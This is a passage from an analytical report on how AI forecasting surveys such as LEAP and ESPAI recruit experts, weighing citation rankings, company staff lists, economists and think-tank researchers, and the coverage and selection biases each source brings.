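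The organisers took the highest-scoring papers from each conference and year, favouring recent ones. They sought 40 authors each from ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2024, 20 from each conference's previous year, and 10 from each earlier year back to 2021. They invited only the lead author of each paper, or the next author if they could not find the lead author's contact details. The lead author in machine learning is usually the person who did most of the work, and often a doctoral student, so the rule fits the aim of finding younger researchers.

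In a later round, the organisers used CSRankings, a ranking of university computer science departments, to invite the eight top-ranked professors at each of the top ten institutions in its AI category. This method quickly finds 80 active academics, but it adds yet more people from the most prestigious universities. It would exclude a professor with an outstanding record at the eleventh-ranked department even though it includes the eighth-ranked professor at the tenth.

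### How publication and citation lists go wrong

Some of the 42 OpenAlex topics that LEAP used look out of place in a search for experts on the future of AI. They include reinforcement learning and explainable AI, but also mapping likely mineral deposits, earthquake warnings and forecasting solar radiation. None has large language models, robotics or AI safety in its name, although papers on language models would presumably appear under natural language processing. OpenAlex attaches three topics to each paper, and LEAP's search accepts a match on any of them, so a paper can count even if AI is only its third most important subject.

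The strangest topics probably have little effect on the list, because few papers about mineral deposits are cited enough to put their authors in the top 200. The more serious risk is that OpenAlex attaches an AI topic to a very highly cited paper from medicine or statistics, since one such mistake could add several people who have never worked on AI. The organisers could have reduced this risk by accepting only papers whose main topic was on their list of topics, an option that Murphy and colleagues mention.

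LEAP's ranking also gives every co-author full credit for a paper. If 100 people write a paper that gains 6,000 citations a year, each is credited with all 6,000, as many as author B earned with three papers. In principle, one such paper could fill all 100 of the early- and mid-career places. Splitting the credit would give each person only 60 citations a year, but the large teams behind major AI systems would almost vanish from the ranking, and they include some of the people whose knowledge a forecasting panel most needs. A compromise would be to give full credit only to the main contributors. LEAP's organisers do something similar when they list company staff, choosing a model's core contributors where its paper identifies them.

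ESPAI also invites all co-authors, but the effect is milder. A paper with ten authors brings ten invitations, so large teams have more influence than small ones. But each author gets only one invitation, however popular the paper becomes.

Any ranking of authors also depends on the database assigning papers to the right people. Many researchers share a name, and some publish under several versions of their own. If a database merges two people into one record, their combined citations may reach a level that neither would reach alone. For LEAP, a merged record can also distort career stage. A researcher who first published in 2020 but shares a record with a namesake who started in 1998 would look like a senior author and be left off the early- and mid-career list. If a database splits one person's work between two records, each record has too few citations, and the later one seems to belong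 to a newcomer.

Murphy and colleagues do not say how often these errors affected their lists. Anyone looking up an invitee's contact details would probably notice some merged records, because the papers would not fit the person, but nobody would notice a researcher whom a split record had kept off the list. The risk is presumably greatest for people with very common names, including many Chinese researchers, who are already scarce on LEAP's panel. ESPAI's method is less prone to this problem because researchers qualify with a single paper, regardless of their career totals. ESPAI still has to match each name to the right email address, and the mistaken invitations in its 2024 edition show that this can go wrong too.

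Missing contact details have a more predictable effect, which researchers can estimate with the formula for coverage error. ESPAI's organizers could not reach about 15 percent of the authors on their 2023 list. If those people would have put the chance of some event 10 percentage points higher on average than the rest, leaving them out would lower the overall average by 1.5 points. This is small compared with the disagreement among respondents. But the error has a likely direction, because university addresses often stop working when people leave, so the unreachable authors probably include many who have moved to companies.

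Both kinds of list also miss unpublished work at companies. A researcher who joined an AI laboratory in 2022 and has published nothing since would have dropped off ESPAI's list within a year or two. But that researcher could stay near the top of LEAP's ranking for years, because their older papers would still be collecting citations. Citation lists are therefore better at including established researchers who have moved to companies, which may be their most useful advantage for forecasting. They still leave out an engineer who went straight from university to a laboratory and never published.

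Using a source that companies use does not seem to solve this problem either. O'Donovan and colleagues chose arXiv partly to reach researchers outside universities, but 77 percent of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the other 23 percent included government as well as industry staff. Some of this imbalance may come from company researchers ignoring the invitation. But a search of arXiv finds only people who post papers there, and many of those who build the most advanced systems no longer do.

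## Listing company staff, economists and policy researchers

To reach company staff who do not publish, LEAP's organisers choose AI companies first and then look for the names of technical staff. They list policy researchers in much the same way, starting from think tanks. Economists do publish, and their list starts with citations, as the computer science list does. The organisers later added to it people who had spoken at or attended events on AI and the economy.

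### Laboratories ranked by computing power and by users' votes

Murphy and colleagues used two public rankings to decide which AI laboratories to include. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, publishes data ranking models by training compute, the total calculation used to train a model. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. Each model gets a rating from these votes, and LEAP's organisers used the ratings based on difficult requests.

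Using both rankings reduces the risk of missing an important laboratory, because a company that trains good models with little compute may still rank high on Chatbot Arena. Many companies keep their compute secret, so Epoch AI has to estimate it, and Chatbot Arena's visitors may prefer a friendly answer to a correct one. These errors matter little unless they move a company into or out of the part of the ranking that the organisers used.

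The organisers took the top 15 non-university institutions in each ranking. They sought ten people from each of the top five and six from each of the other ten, or 110 names per ranking and 220 in total. The two rankings together contain 20 laboratories, so ten must appear in both. A laboratory in the top five of both could supply 20 people, and one near the bottom of a single ranking could supply six. OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek lead the combined list.

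The names came from papers and other public records about each laboratory's most recent models. A paper on a large model may credit several hundred people, so the organisers' preference for core contributors is a sensible way to find those who know how a company built its newest system. Their knowledge may be very specialised, however. An engineer who kept thousands of chips running during training could be a core contributor without any particular insight into what the next model can do.

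### Companies with at least $500 million in funding

Many companies develop or use AI without training a leading language model. LEAP's organisers looked for them in Crunchbase, a database of company finances. They selected private AI-related companies that had raised at least $500 million in total, some of it in the previous two years. They then sought 550 randomly chosen engineering and research staff from the 30 companies with the most funding, with 25 from each of the top ten and 15 from each of the next 20. The companies include Databricks (data software), Waymo (driverless taxis) and Anduril Industries (weapons).

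The funding list adds knowledge that the laboratory list lacks. One LEAP question asks what share of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles will provide by 2030, and a Waymo engineer probably knows more about that than most people who train chatbots. But funding reflects what investors hope for, and it favours businesses that need a lot of capital.

The restriction to private companies also excludes publicly traded companies, unless their models rank highly enough to put them on the laboratory list. A chip manufacturer or electricity supplier without a notable model is on neither list. This is a pity, because LEAP includes a question about how much of the country's electricity AI will use.

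### The companies that are missing

The organisers found 209 of the 220 people they wanted from the laboratories, but only 370 of the 550 they wanted from the heavily funded companies. Crunchbase had no contact details for staff at three of the top ten funded companies and seven of the next 20. Murphy and colleagues left these ten companies out of the funding list, and their quotas account for the whole shortfall:

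missing names = (3 × 25) + (7 × 15) = 180 = 550 − 370

For the funding list, the organisers filled their quota at 20 companies and found nobody at the other ten, which include three of the ten companies with the most money. This is worse than losing a third of the names at every company, because the remaining staff could then have represented their missing colleagues.

The laboratory shortfall of only 5 percent makes the coverage look better than it is, because the organisers can fill a laboratory's quota as soon as they find enough publicly named contributors. If a company names 30 of its 1,000 researchers, the organisers can find 20 people to list, but the other 970 have no chance of an invitation. A secretive company can therefore appear fully represented while effectively controlling who is on the list.

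The coverage error formula gives a rough estimate of how much the missing names could matter. Across both industry lists, the organisers failed to find 191 of the 770 people they sought, or 25 percent. Suppose these people would have put the chance of some event 10 percentage points higher, on average, than those on the lists. If everyone on the lists answered, the industry average would be 2.5 points too low. Industry has a quarter of the weight in LEAP's combined results, so the average for all experts would be only about 0.6 points too low. The gap therefore matters little for the whole panel, but more for anyone who wants to know what staff at AI companies think.

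It is hard to say whether the missing staff would give higher or lower forecasts, because the reasons companies don't list their staff don't all suggest the same opinion of AI. A company may work for the military, fear that competitors will recruit its staff, or never have bothered to publish a staff page.

In later rounds, the organisers sought another 25 people from each of the top five laboratories in each ranking, and 15 more from each of the next ten. They also sought 50 more from each of the top ten funded companies and 25 more from each of the others. The industry list grew from 561 names to 1,640, but the extra names don't improve coverage of companies that have no public contacts.

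### Economists who write about AI

To find economists, Murphy and colleagues searched RePEc, a database of economics research. Economics papers usually have subject codes from the *Journal of Economic Literature*'s classification system, which let researchers search by topic.

The main search used one code, O33, which covers technological change, its consequences and how new technology spreads. The organisers kept papers with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title, abstract or keywords. They added up each author's age-adjusted citations, much as they had for computer scientists, and selected everyone in the top 300 who had public contact details.

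A second search left out the AI terms and covered two more areas: the management of innovation and research (O32), and economic growth and productivity (O4). The organisers meant to invite the top 50 authors but invited 57 because of a clerical error, which should have done no harm.

The two searches produced about 335 people. The organisers considered this group less selective than their others, so they kept only people who had at least 400 citations or belonged to one of the top 50 institutions in RePEc's ranking. This removed only about 12 people and left 323, partly because a candidate had to pass just one of the two tests. A new lecturer with 20 citations, for example, would qualify by working at a top-50 institution.

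The median economist on the list had 2,441 citations, a small fraction of what the most-cited computer scientists had. Much of this difference arises because machine learning papers are cited much more often than economics papers. But the organisers also went further down the ranking in economics. Machine learning is such a large field that its top 300 authors are all famous within it, whereas a list of the top 300 on the economics of AI has to include people whom few economists outside the topic would recognise.

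The main search probably misses some relevant economists too. A paper on how chatbots affect wages might have only labour economics codes, so a search of O33 would not find it. The search would also miss papers about robots or automation that never use the term "artificial intelligence", although such papers contain much of the evidence on how earlier machines affected employment. The broader search could pick up some of their authors, but it had only 57 places, and some of those probably went to business school researchers whose papers on how companies organise innovation are listed under O32. Searching several codes for a wider set of AI-related words would have been better.

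### Leading economists in general

To reach prominent economists outside this specialism, LEAP's organisers invited 60 current and former members of the US Economic Experts Panel, run by the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school. All members are senior faculty at elite research universities, according to Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels*.

The panel's expertise is broad. The polls on the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page cover health insurance, Brexit, climate change and the duties of company directors. When the Clark Center asked panel members about AI, most were unsure how large its effects would be, though they agreed on the direction of its effect on productivity, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

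Specialists and leading generalists have different strengths. Someone who has spent three years studying generative AI in offices will know the surveys of how many people use it and for how long, which helps in predicting its share of work hours. An expert on long-run growth may know little about chatbots but a lot about why a century of major inventions barely changed the growth rate of the US economy. Economists who write about AI may also share AI researchers' tendency to expect a lot from it, while generalists may have an outdated idea of what it can do.

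Roughly seven in ten of the economists on LEAP's original list came from the narrow AI search, so most were AI specialists. Karger and colleagues' study, which several of the same researchers organised, also reports the views of "economists", but only 22 percent of those in its sampling frame worked on AI. Another 67 percent worked on growth and technological change, and 11 percent were well-known economists such as Nobel laureates.

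Karger and colleagues treat the three groups as separate populations, which is the better practice because readers can see which kind of economist a result describes. However, they had little success recruiting well-known economists, who made up only two of the 69 economists in the final sample. LEAP's organisers may have had similar trouble with the Clark Center's panel, so the panel's 60 places on the list don't guarantee that leading generalists had much influence on the forecasts.

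### Checking whether listed economists are economists

LEAP's filter tests whether people are prominent, but a highly cited author of a paper on technological change could be a sociologist or an engineer. Karger and colleagues checked group membership more thoroughly. After their survey, they removed respondents who did not meet the definition of the group they were supposed to represent.

The check removed 21 of the 90 economists (23 percent), but only three of 30 industry respondents and two of 27 policy respondents, whom the researchers had found mainly through their employers. These numbers are small, and the definition of an economist may have been harder to meet, but the difference suggests that a search for economists lets in more of the wrong people than a list of company or think-tank staff. That makes sense, because a staff page at least confirms where somebody works, while a subject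 code describes only the paper.

### Speakers and attendees at events

When LEAP needed more economists, the organisers searched for events on the economics of AI held since 2022 in the United States or online. Each event's name had to combine a term such as "AI" or "automation" with one such as "labor market", "productivity" or "inequality", and the organisers also checked by hand that the event was relevant. They invited the speakers and attendees whose names were public, and applied the same test of citations or institution as before. Most of the later growth in the economics list, from 391 names to 773, came from these events.

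An event programme is more up to date than a citation ranking. It can include an economist whose first paper on AI is still a draft, or a central bank researcher who follows the subject closely but writes mainly for colleagues. But attending is weak evidence of expertise, since people go to conferences to learn about unfamiliar subjects.

A more awkward problem is that the choice of events gave OpenAI a say, probably without its knowledge, in which economists would forecast the effects of its own products. LEAP's organisers searched for events held by universities' academic associations, policy institutes, regional Federal Reserve banks and the five AI companies with the most training compute. In the list they used, OpenAI and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco each appear about ten times, and no other AI company appears. A company has no reason to invite only admirers, and some of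 the economists at OpenAI's events are surely sceptics. Even so, the organisers could easily have avoided the problem by leaving out events that AI companies host.

### Research staff at think tanks

Murphy and colleagues built the policy list from two lists of think tanks that work on AI. One comes from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and the other is a ranking of the best AI policy think tanks in the *2020 Global Go To Think Tank Index Report*. They included every organisation on either list. For a general think tank such as Brookings, they considered only its AI programme or staff with relevant expertise. If a think tank had several AI programmes, they counted each one separately. This gave 62 organisations or programmes. They randomly chose five researchers from the staff pages of each, or fewer where there were not enough names.

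The ranking dates from two years before ChatGPT's release, so it can't include any institute founded later, and it may include programmes that have since lost their staff or turned to other subjects. Adding the Horizon list should fill many of the gaps, but older organisations can qualify through either list, while newer ones can qualify only through Horizon's. The organisers evidently noticed at least one omission, because they invited Epoch AI's research staff separately.

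The policy group is broad enough to include Epoch AI, which mainly collects and analyses data on AI, including the compute figures that LEAP used to rank laboratories. Epoch AI also created the FrontierMath benchmark, on which LEAP asks for forecasts. Its researchers should be excellent at forecasting that benchmark, but they may not know more than a computer scientist about how governments will regulate AI.

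Taking five people from every programme gives small programmes disproportionate influence. If one programme has five researchers who would all put the chance of an event at 60 percent, and another has 100 who would all say 20 percent, the average of five replies from each is 40 percent. Counting every researcher equally would give about 22 percent.

There is a reasonable case for equal draws. Think tanks often have a recognisable point of view, and a government that consults two of them will probably want a briefing from each, whatever their size. Equal draws also stop a few large institutions from dominating the group. But they make representation depend on how a think tank divides its work. One with three AI programmes gets 15 places, while an otherwise identical one with a single programme gets five.

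The random draw usefully prevents the organisers from choosing people they know or agree with, but it fits less well with LEAP's aim of representing prominent experts. A minister who calls a think tank will probably speak to its director or best-known specialist, while the draw is just as likely to pick an analyst who joined last month. The think-tank staff and the engineers chosen at random from heavily funded companies are therefore closer to a sample of ordinary professionals than of prominent ones.

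### Extra invitations where few people replied

The organisers later added people to the policy list from institutions with low response rates. They invited another 20 people from each institution where the rate was 10 percent or less, and another ten where it was above 10 and up to 20 percent. An institution with five original invitees therefore received 20 more invitations if nobody had replied, ten if one person had, and none if two or more had.

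This rule helps balance institutions among respondents but makes the list of invitees much less balanced. An institution whose staff ignored the first invitation could end up with 25 names, five times as many as one whose staff replied readily. The policy list grew from 367 names to 881, so institutions with unresponsive staff now probably make up most of it. The full list therefore gives a distorted picture of the AI policy world, and the weighting targets rightly ignore the later additions.

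The rule also cannot make the new respondents typical of their institution. If only one in 20 people at a think tank is willing to take part, inviting more people will add respondents, but they will all come from the unusual minority who are interested.

### Why there is no list of officials

None of LEAP's sources is a list of serving officials. Compiling one would take more work than copying a staff page, but organisers could start with the AI leads that some government agencies name publicly, the staff of national AI safety institutes, and advisers to the legislative committees that deal with technology.

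Practical problems may explain the omission. Officials often need permission to take part in outside surveys, and those whose employers restrict outside income might not be able to accept LEAP's payments. Some would be reluctant to predict the results of decisions they might have to make. A survey could offer to drop the payment and promise anonymity, but many officials would probably still refuse.

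Retired officials would be a useful compromise. They know how slowly a government can adopt a new rule and how an agency behaves after an accident, and they are freer than serving officials to say so. Some are presumably in LEAP already because they work at think tanks. Karger and colleagues went slightly further by including government-affiliated research organisations, but they restricted their policy group to the United States.

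### TIME's list of influential people

LEAP's organisers also invited people whom *TIME* magazine had named among the 100 most influential people in AI in 2023 or 2024. The two *TIME* lists contain 173 different people. Some were already on another LEAP list. The organisers assigned most of the others to one of the four fields and excluded anyone who did not fit.

*TIME*'s editors choose people for their influence, which suits LEAP's target better than it would suit a survey of technical opinion. Policymakers are likely to have heard of these people, and some of them, such as founders of small companies or campaigners without academic posts, might not appear on any other list. It also helps that somebody outside the project chose the names. But a magazine's editors want a varied and interesting list, so they may prefer a newcomer with a good story to a more knowledgeable person readers already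 know.

Twelve of the honorees took part in at least one of LEAP's first three surveys. They make up less than 4 percent of the expert panel, so their effect on the overall medians must be small.

The table brings together the sources for the three fields and the *TIME* list.

| Field | Source of names | First round | Later additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Contributors to leading laboratories' models | 209 of 220 sought | 25 or 15 per laboratory, per ranking |
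| Industry | Technical staff of heavily funded companies | 370 of 550 sought | 50 or 25 per company |
| Economics | Cited authors from RePEc | 323 | none |
| Economics | Clark Center's US panel | 60 | none |
| Economics | Speakers and attendees at events | none | all with public names who passed the filter |
| Policy | Researchers at 62 think tanks or programmes | up to 310 | 20 or 10 where few replied |
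| All four | *TIME*'s lists for 2023 and 2024 | 173, with some overlap | none |

The first-round policy list has 367 names, of which think tanks supplied at most 310. The rest were probably a mixture of *TIME* honorees and Epoch AI staff. Murphy and colleagues excluded Epoch AI's staff from the weighting targets, which may also explain why policy makes up 21 percent of the names on the original lists but only 16 percent in the shares they report elsewhere.

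### Sorting people by their current employer

LEAP's organisers ask each new member for their main affiliation and use it to assign a field, whichever list the person came from. As a result, nearly half of the industry group came from outside the company quotas. Of its 76 members, 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and another 21 have a connection with one of the other laboratories or funded companies that the organisers targeted. The remaining 35 came from the computer science lists, recommendations by other invitees, or another field, and they include people who were chosen for their citations and happen to work for a company.

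Sorting by employer makes it easier to see whether people with a financial interest in AI give different forecasts. It is less useful for comparing kinds of knowledge, because an economist at OpenAI counts as industry and a computer scientist at RAND counts as policy. Their training may affect their forecasts more than their current job does. If the organisers recorded both training and employer, they could compare, for example, economists at universities with economists at AI companies, although some of the groups would be very small.

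The organisers reassign only people who join, because they don't know the current employer of everybody they invited. For the weighting target, which is based on the original list, they leave each person in the field where they found them. A researcher who moved from a university to Google can therefore count as a computer scientist in the weighting target and as an industry expert among the respondents.

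### What a list of employees can reach

The citation records of LEAP's members suggest that employer lists reach people whom publication lists would miss. Murphy and colleagues found citation figures for 95 percent of the computer scientists and 96 percent of the economists on the panel, but for only 59 percent of the industry group. Some of the other industry members may have records that are hard to match, but many have probably published little or nothing.

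These lists still cover only technical staff at companies that make AI. Several of LEAP's questions are about how widely people will use AI at work, which depends on decisions by banks, hospitals, shops and law firms. A hospital manager who cancelled an AI contract because staff refused to use it would have relevant experience but no way to join the panel. The lists also leave out people who sell AI products, who learn early which customers are buying and which are having second thoughts. Pew's survey was better placed to find such people because it included speakers from trade events.

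Lists of employees also go out of date quickly, which is a problem for a panel that the organisers plan to run for at least three years. By mid-2026 LEAP had reached its eighth survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. One set of questions covered near-term progress on a benchmark from the research organisation METR that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Someone who was training a leading model when they joined the panel in 2025 would have had valuable information in the first year, but much less by mid-2026 if they had since left the company.

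Organisers could draw a new sample from the current leading companies every year, but changes in the panel's median would then be as hard to interpret as changes between editions of ESPAI. Organisers could solve this by publishing the original members' forecasts separately, as long as enough of them were still answering.

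## Choosing between top-cited researchers and practitioners

Practitioners are people who build AI systems for a living, usually at companies. LEAP's organisers invited both highly cited researchers and company engineers. An organiser with less money may have to favour one group, and so decide whether citations or practical experience is the better sign of expertise.

Some practitioners are also top-cited researchers. Murphy and colleagues report a median of 9,100 citations for the LEAP industry members who have citation records, compared with 7,100 for its computer scientists. If the 41 percent of industry members without records have published almost nothing, the median for the whole industry group is at about the 15th percentile of those with records, presumably far below 9,100. Survey designers could have used a citation list to find the well-known scientists who moved to companies, so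 they mainly have to decide how hard to look for the engineers who hardly publish.

### What citations show

Thousands of people have usually found a highly cited researcher's work useful. They had no stake in who would later be eligible for a forecasting survey, so their citations are a fairly independent judgement of the researcher's contribution. A job title is weaker evidence because it reflects one employer's decision.

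Public standing also matters if the forecasts are for policymakers, as LEAP's are. A minister will probably take a forecast more seriously if it comes from the field's best-known scientists, even though their fame doesn't make them accurate.

The third advantage is that other people can reproduce the list. Müller and Bostrom selected the 100 top authors in artificial intelligence, ranked by citations over all years in Microsoft Academic Search in May 2013. Anyone who ran that search at the time should have found nearly the same names. There is no comparable ranking of engineers, so an organiser has to choose companies and then choose or randomly draw staff from them.

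### What citations miss

Citation rankings measure past influence. The one that Müller and Bostrom used included authors who had died, so they went down the list until they had 100 living ones. Even a newcomer whose papers gained an exceptional 10,000 citations a year would need almost 14 years to match the median author on LEAP's first citation lists. Adjusting for the age of papers helps, but many of the people at the top of any such list became known for work on earlier methods and may now spend more time managing research than doing it.

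Popular subfields also produce more citations. Suppose one subfield publishes 20,000 papers a year and another 500, and each paper cites 40 earlier ones from its own subfield. The large subfield generates 800,000 citations a year and the small one 20,000. If one researcher in each subfield receives 1 percent of its citations, the one in the large subfield gets 8,000 a year and the one in the small subfield gets 200, though both are equally important to their colleagues.

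This could bias a panel towards whichever approach is fashionable. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Forty-six percent of those from conferences on general AI chose whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain in software), but none of the top-cited authors did. However, Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, so an unbalanced mix of subfields may distort the dates less than one might expect.

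Citations don't measure forecasting skill either. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the 2016 edition of ESPAI, cites a long-term study by Philip Tetlock in which political experts predicted outcomes worse than crude statistical extrapolation did. Grace and colleagues hope AI researchers will do better, because long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been impressively regular, and some measures of AI performance have followed similar trends. This is a reasonable argument for surveying people who follow the trends, but not for choosing the most famous of them, because a doctoral student can extrapolate a trend just as well.

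Top-cited authors may also make the same mistakes. Averaging many guesses works best when their errors are independent, but a citation ranking can include several co-authors of one famous paper, who probably share many assumptions. Surveying colleagues at one AI laboratory poses the same problem.

### What practitioners know

The 2023 edition of ESPAI has a good example of a question for practitioners. Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks, such as building a website that handles payments, would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement the task in less than a year if it chose to. Staff at those laboratories see in their daily work what the laboratories can do, while a conference author at a university has to guess.

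Staff also see models before the public does. If a company finishes training a model in March and releases it in September, then for six months its engineers know roughly what the next benchmark scores will be. They know about unpublished failures too. If a laboratory abandons a promising method after a year of work and never publishes the result, outside researchers may still expect a breakthrough from it.

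Practical experience also helps in judging which of a system's limitations will be hard to remove. In LEAP's first survey, Murphy and colleagues asked members to name the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in 2025. For the second survey, they turned the answers into a list that included false but plausible statements, shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. An engineer who has tried to give a model long-term memory has probably learned whether the main obstacle is cost or an unsolved scientific problem.

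Most of this advantage is short-lived. On LEAP's question about the share of US work hours that generative AI assists, the standard deviation of the experts' combined predictions was 5.7 percentage points for 2025 and 22 for 2030. Knowing the 2025 figure exactly would still have left most of the uncertainty about 2030. Inside knowledge of an unreleased model should likewise be less useful for longer-range forecasts, and may be worth very little for a forecast about 2040.

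### Money, confidentiality and hiring

Staff at AI companies often own shares in them, whose value depends partly on how much people expect from AI. Staff gain little by exaggerating in a confidential survey, so deliberate distortion is probably rare. It is more likely that having savings in a company leads them to sincerely believe in its prospects, which would tend to raise their forecasts of what AI can do and lower their estimates of the harm it might cause.

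Professors can have financial interests too. Some advise companies or found their own, and a citation list doesn't show which professors do. Organisers could ask all respondents about shares and consulting work, then publish the median forecast with and without those who have a substantial interest.

Confidentiality poses a more practical difficulty, because several LEAP members skip questions on which they hold inside information and so finish quickly. The organisers therefore don't treat speed alone as a sign of carelessness. Murphy and colleagues exclude people only if they average both less than 15 minutes per survey and fewer than ten words when explaining their answers. Two experts met both conditions in the first three surveys.

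The waivers hardly affect LEAP's overall median. Suppose 329 experts answer a question and another ten, who know that the true figure will be high, waive it. If those ten had answered, the median would have moved up by only five places in the ranking of answers:

middle of 329 answers = 165th; middle of 339 answers = 170th

Five places in such a large group would usually be a small change. A pooled median makes poor use of inside knowledge even when insiders are willing to share it, because it gives ten people who know the answer the same weight as ten who are guessing. Organisers who recruit practitioners for what they know should therefore publish the practitioners' median separately, along with the number of waivers for each question.

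Some practitioners may answer the survey but, to be safe, use only public information. Their forecasts would then be no more informative than those of any other well-read engineer, and nobody outside their company could tell they were holding back.

Hiring and job choice also affect which opinions are common among practitioners. Suppose half of all AI graduates expect rapid progress, and these graduates are three times as likely as the others to join a leading laboratory. Then 75 percent of the laboratories' new staff will expect rapid progress before they have seen any unreleased models. If laboratory staff give earlier dates than academics, the reason could be their inside knowledge, their equity or the beliefs they already held when they applied.

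A panel such as LEAP could partly separate these explanations by following members who change jobs. If a professor starts forecasting earlier dates only after she joins a laboratory, prior belief is an unlikely explanation. It would still be hard to tell whether she changed her mind because of new information or because she now owned shares, unless her short-range forecasts also became more accurate.

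### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom's survey is the clearest comparison of top-cited authors with other groups. They define HLMI as AI that can match an ordinary person in most jobs, which is an easier standard than ESPAI's. The last three columns give each group's median estimate of the year by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
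|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The most-cited authors, who are senior and internationally known, gave the same 50 percent year as the members of the Greek association, who are published researchers in one small country. This suggests that prominence makes little difference to the date, but both groups are small and most people in them didn't reply.

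The people from the conferences on general AI gave a median date of 2040 for HLMI. Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to the view that research should return to the goal of general AI, so optimism about that goal may be why they attended. They supplied 42 percent of the replies, which helps explain why the overall median is 2040 when the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The median from a survey of top-cited authors alone would have been 2050.

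The groups disagreed more about what would follow HLMI. The median top-cited author gave a 50 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of HLMI, while the median respondent from the general AI conferences gave 90 percent. The average probability of an existential catastrophe was 8 percent among top-cited authors and 24 percent among respondents from those conferences.

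These results can't show whether researchers or practitioners are the better choice, because none of the four groups consists of company staff. Most people at the general AI conferences did technical work, but they didn't necessarily have access to a leading company's unreleased systems.

### Citations and seniority in the 2016 survey

According to Murphy and colleagues' summary of the 2016 ESPAI, respondents had less time in the field and fewer citations than non-respondents, and this was associated with more optimistic views about when HLMI would arrive. If so, a survey that attracts junior researchers would produce dates that are too early.

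The first half of the summary is right, since respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents, and had fewer citations. But the second half is stronger than the data allow. Grace and colleagues state that neither citations nor seniority predicted respondents' HLMI dates. Their regression estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Its outcome was the logarithm of the number of years until HLMI, so a coefficient *b* multiplies the expected number of years by e^*b*.

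| Characteristic | Coefficient | p-value | Change in years until HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| More citations (one standard deviation, log scale) | −0.10 | 0.45 | 10% fewer |
| Greater seniority (one standard deviation) | +0.10 | 0.47 | 10% more |
| Question asked for years, not probabilities | −0.34 | 0.04 | 29% fewer |
| First degree in North America, not Asia | +1.05 | below 0.001 | 186% more |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero. For both citations and seniority it is almost one half, so chance could easily have produced both results. Junior researchers gave slightly earlier dates, as Murphy and colleagues suggest, but researchers with few citations gave slightly later ones. People who have been in the field longer usually have more citations, so the two effects would nearly cancel out for a typical senior researcher.

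The 2017 version of the paper shows no clear link between seniority and forecast dates, but its data don't rule out a large one. The standard error implies a 95 percent range for seniority's effect from about 15 percent fewer years to 42 percent more. The survey's overall forecast gave HLMI an even chance within 45 years, and 42 percent of that is 19 years. Murphy and colleagues cite the 2018 journal version and may have relied on an analysis that is not in the 2017 version.

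Grace and colleagues do not give separate forecasts for academic and industry respondents to their 2016 survey, though they report that 82 percent worked in academia and 21 percent in industry, with some evidently in both.

### Citations, seniority and employer in the 2023 survey

The 2023 edition gave a similar result for dates. Grace and colleagues divided respondents into quarters by citations and by time in the field, and found no significant effect of either on HLMI forecasts. But they had this information for only a small part of the sample, so each quarter contained between 36 and 65 people. A difference of several years could easily go undetected in groups that small. More than 1,700 people answered the HLMI question, so looking up citations for all of them would have produced quarters of more than 400 people.

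Seniority may matter slightly more for opinions about risk. Among all participants, 57.8 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The share was almost the same, 56.3 percent, among people with at least 10,000 citations. It was 54.4 percent among those with at least five years in their current field, 51.4 percent with at least ten and 48 percent with at least 20. Grace and colleagues say that seniority had little effect, which is fair for citations, but the decline with experience is steady enough to justify a proper test.

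They also compared academia with industry. The median industry respondent gave a 12.75 percent chance to an extremely good long-run outcome from HLMI and 30 percent to a good one, while the median academic gave 10 and 25 percent. Both groups' medians were 15 percent for a bad outcome, 5 percent for an extremely bad one, and, on a separate question, 5 percent for human extinction. Industry researchers were a little more hopeful but no less worried, which is at most weak evidence that financial interest affects their answers.

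Grace and colleagues do not report separate HLMI dates for industry and academia. They checked whether respondents' characteristics were associated with their forecast dates, and the only clear association they describe is with the region where respondents earned their first degree. The difference between respondents in industry and academia was therefore probably small.

ESPAI invites only recent authors, so the industry respondents in this comparison were company researchers who still publish. Of people in industry, they share the most knowledge with academics. Engineers at secretive laboratories might answer quite differently, but ESPAI can't show whether they would.

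How much thought a person has given to a question may matter more than their citations or employer. People who had thought a lot about the extinction question gave a median of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent among those who had thought little about it. But as with the general AI conferences, people who are already worried may think about it most.

### Combining the two

Organisers can survey both groups. Citations and seniority seem to have little effect on the dates experts forecast, so a mixed list is unlikely to change the headline forecast much. Its main benefit is including people with different kinds of knowledge.

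Citations accumulate slowly, and the simplest way to correct for this is to set quotas by career stage. Outsiders can still check that the selection followed the rule. Surveys can reach even newer researchers by also inviting people who recently led a well-reviewed paper. These researchers have usually run experiments with current methods, so they have some of a practitioner's knowledge without necessarily owning shares in an AI company or being bound by a confidentiality agreement. But most of them have not worked with a leading company's unreleased models.

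LEAP uses all these sources for its computer scientists, but a mixed invitation list doesn't guarantee a balanced panel. Of the 76 computer scientists in the first three surveys, ten were among the 200 most-cited authors, 23 had written top-rated conference papers, and eight others were highly cited doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The most-cited authors therefore have little influence on the group's median, which matters if the organisers present it as the opinion of top-cited scientists.

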